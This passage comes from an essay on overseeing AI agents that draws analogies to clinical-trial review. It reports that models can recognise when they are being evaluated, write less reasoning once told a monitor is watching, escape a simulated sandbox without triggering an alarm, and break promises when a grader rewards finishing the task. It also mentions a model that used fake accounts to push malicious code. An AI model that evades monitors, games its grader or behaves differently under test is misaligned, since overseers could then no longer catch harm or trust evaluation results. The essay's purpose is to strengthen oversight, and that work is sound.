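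*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways a review of written reasoning can fail: the reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may be too hard to understand, or the reviewer may draw the wrong conclusion from clear reasoning. A better reviewer can help with the last two problems but can't recover information the model didn't write down.

The best argument for relying on models' written reasoning is that they sometimes need to write it out to complete a task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that in all eleven models it tested, the reasoning stayed informative on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing. If dangerous tasks are usually this hard, the written reasoning should usually contain evidence of them.

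That protection shrinks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI's study of eleven models concludes that developers must check each model separately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training can make reasoning more informative, but leaves open how well the gain survives further training.

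Outside reviewers may have even less information. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models show users only summaries of their reasoning.

Requiring reviewers to record more doesn't reliably help. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two small AI reviewers had to copy out a key figure for the option they recommended. Across 288 cases, one reviewer found the best option 17 times with this requirement and 23 times without it. The other improved from 24 to 34, but its rate of following the task's rules fell from 99% to 94%.

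An overseer should still assemble the file as carefully as a trial's endpoint office does, and should include what the surrounding software did as well as what the agent did. In the banking study, the researchers had to correct nine of the person's labels because the coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's system had run.

The overseer also needs to give more weight to a log the agent can't edit than to the agent's own account, a rule that trials seldom need. An innocent explanation from the agent is only weak evidence in its favour, because it could write the same explanation whether or not it was true. If the agent writes that it is about to break a rule, however, that is strong evidence against it.

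### Actions that finish before the verdict

A trial committee can take months because the patient's own doctor has already treated the patient. Arguably, this is a good model for AI too. Something fast would intervene at the time and the experts would judge later, as in the clinics' charter in the previous section.

A hospital doctor in a clinical trial has years of training and can examine the patient, while the first reviewer of an AI agent's actions may be a small model reading a log. If that model lets a harmful action through, an expert's correct verdict the next day comes too late to prevent it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, the first tier blocks 80 immediately, and experts later identify 15 of the other 20. The two tiers have found 95% of the harmful actions but prevented only 80%. Better experts could find the remaining five, but the share prevented would still be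 80%.

AISI's response to the July incident was mostly preventive. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the runs and reassessed its test design. Its stated principle is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A system built on that principle can block a connection without first judging the model's intentions.

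Slow review is still useful for finding out how often something happened. In separate incidents, a configuration error had given Anthropic's models internet access. Anthropic then scanned transcripts for signs of such access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. People would have needed about 767,000 hours to read those transcripts at five minutes each.

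Double reading, arbitration and audits remain useful for measuring harm after the fact. Experts can also settle some questions before an agent starts work, such as which actions it may never take without approval. But an overseer usually can't hold a pending action for two separate readings and then an arbiter, unless little is lost by delaying it.

### Models that notice the test

An AI model can behave differently under scrutiny, because it may detect from the situation that someone is testing it. In a clinical trial, the doctors may respond to a committee's scrutiny, but a disease such as a blood clot doesn't.

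AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching.

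AISI also asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. For earlier models, under 15% of attempts succeeded without an alarm. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

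A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Using readings of the model's internal activity, a judge scored 43% of the audit transcripts as showing that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The effect of test awareness is also uncertain in the follow-up tests to the July incident, where newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

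If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, test results can be badly wrong. Suppose it produces harmful answers 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time otherwise, and it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations but only 5% of real ones. Testers will measure a harmful answer rate of about 0.56%, while the rate for users will be about 1.9%. Running more tests would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it, just as enrolling more patients in a trial doesn't correct differential error.

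Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to measure a related problem they call reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

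To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The measure is the difference between the copies:

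reward-seeking gap = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty, and far less honest when it didn't. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. In coding tasks about harmless style choices, the models also increasingly favored the grader's preferences as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts between users, company leaders and EU law.

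These versions had no safety training and o3 is an old model, so the percentages don't apply to the models people use now. The method also worked less well in one check, on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users. But the experiment shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it believes about its judge.

Site doctors probably diagnose more carefully when they know a committee will check their work, and a model that expects expert review might behave better too. If it can't tell which outputs experts will read, it would have to behave well on all of them.

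Experts' verdicts on AI outputs often become training labels. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers the experts approve, including harmful ones they failed to recognise. Suppose a model produces 90 obviously harmful answers, of which experts miss 2%, and 10 subtly harmful ones, of which they miss 40%. Overall, they miss about 6% of the 100. Training on their verdicts then cuts the obvious ones to 9 but the subtle ones only to 8. The model now produces far fewer harmful answers, but the experts miss about 3.4 of the 17, or 20%, so their false-negative rate has more than tripled even though they are reading as carefully as before.

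Error rates for AI outputs therefore go out of date, unlike those for strokes, and an overseer has to measure them again after each round of training. Random audits of real use remain more useful than staged tests, provided the overseer draws the sample after the outputs exist. Blinding also remains useful, but it has to cover the model as well as the reviewers, so that, as far as possible, the model can't tell a test from ordinary work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

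### When the AI is the better reviewer

Trial designers give the committee the final decision because they expect it to be more accurate than the investigators at the trial sites. In AI oversight, the first tier may already be as accurate as the people above it.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested three-person committees and a Claude Sonnet model on 3,957 items, which included spotting deception, unsafe plans and false claims. The committees answered 62.5% correctly and the model 65.3%.

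| Share of items | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

When people and the AI disagreed, the people were right only 45% of the time, so letting them overrule the AI would have made the results slightly worse. Always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but nobody has found a good way to do that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and reviewers. Even with the best routing rule for each, chosen in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), had similar results, with 68.9% for the AI, 49.9% for people and 69.3% for the combination.

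Both studies recruited people online, which is a serious limitation because a cardiologist or security engineer would probably do better in their own field. But AI has also done well against specialists. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as the best human reviewer's on nearly half of the papers. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human did, but more of their points were wrong. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so the comparison may now favour AI more.

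Experts who review AI outputs could use an AI assistant, which often makes people more accurate. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI help raised the share of stroke treatment decisions that non-specialists got right from 60% to 85%, while the gain for expert specialists was not statistically significant. A first tier of generalists with AI help may therefore be almost as accurate as the experts.

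However, people who do better with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Combining the two improved results when the person was better alone and worsened them when the AI was. The paper also cites a trial in which doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

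More worrying for oversight, seeing an AI's answers may make people less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw the model's suggested answers were right on only 20.6%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison is observational, so other differences may explain part of the drop, but the drop is consistent with anchoring. Even noticing an error may not be enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching agreed much less with errors that the researchers had planted in an AI's ratings than with its correct ratings, but changed only 21% of their own ratings in response to the errors, against 17% when the AI was right.

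If the experts are no longer more accurate than the AI, the overseer cannot treat their verdict as automatically final. A separate human reading is still useful because people make different mistakes from models. In Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of people and models correlated at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. This is another reason for people to answer before they see the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion.

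Some questions remain for people to decide, however accurate the AI becomes. For example, a clinic decides whether its agent may change a prescription, and an AI reviewer can predict that decision but can't overrule it.

On questions of fact, the overseer also needs a new way to measure accuracy. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time, an AI reviewer is right 95% of the time, and their errors on yes-or-no cases are independent. The AI and the experts will agree on 86% of cases, so an overseer who uses the experts' verdicts as the reference will conclude that the AI is less accurate than the experts. An AI that copied the experts' verdicts, including their mistakes, would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time. The overseer needs answers that come from neither the experts nor the AI, such as problems planted in advance or outcomes that emerge later, like the interval cancers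 in the MASAI trial.
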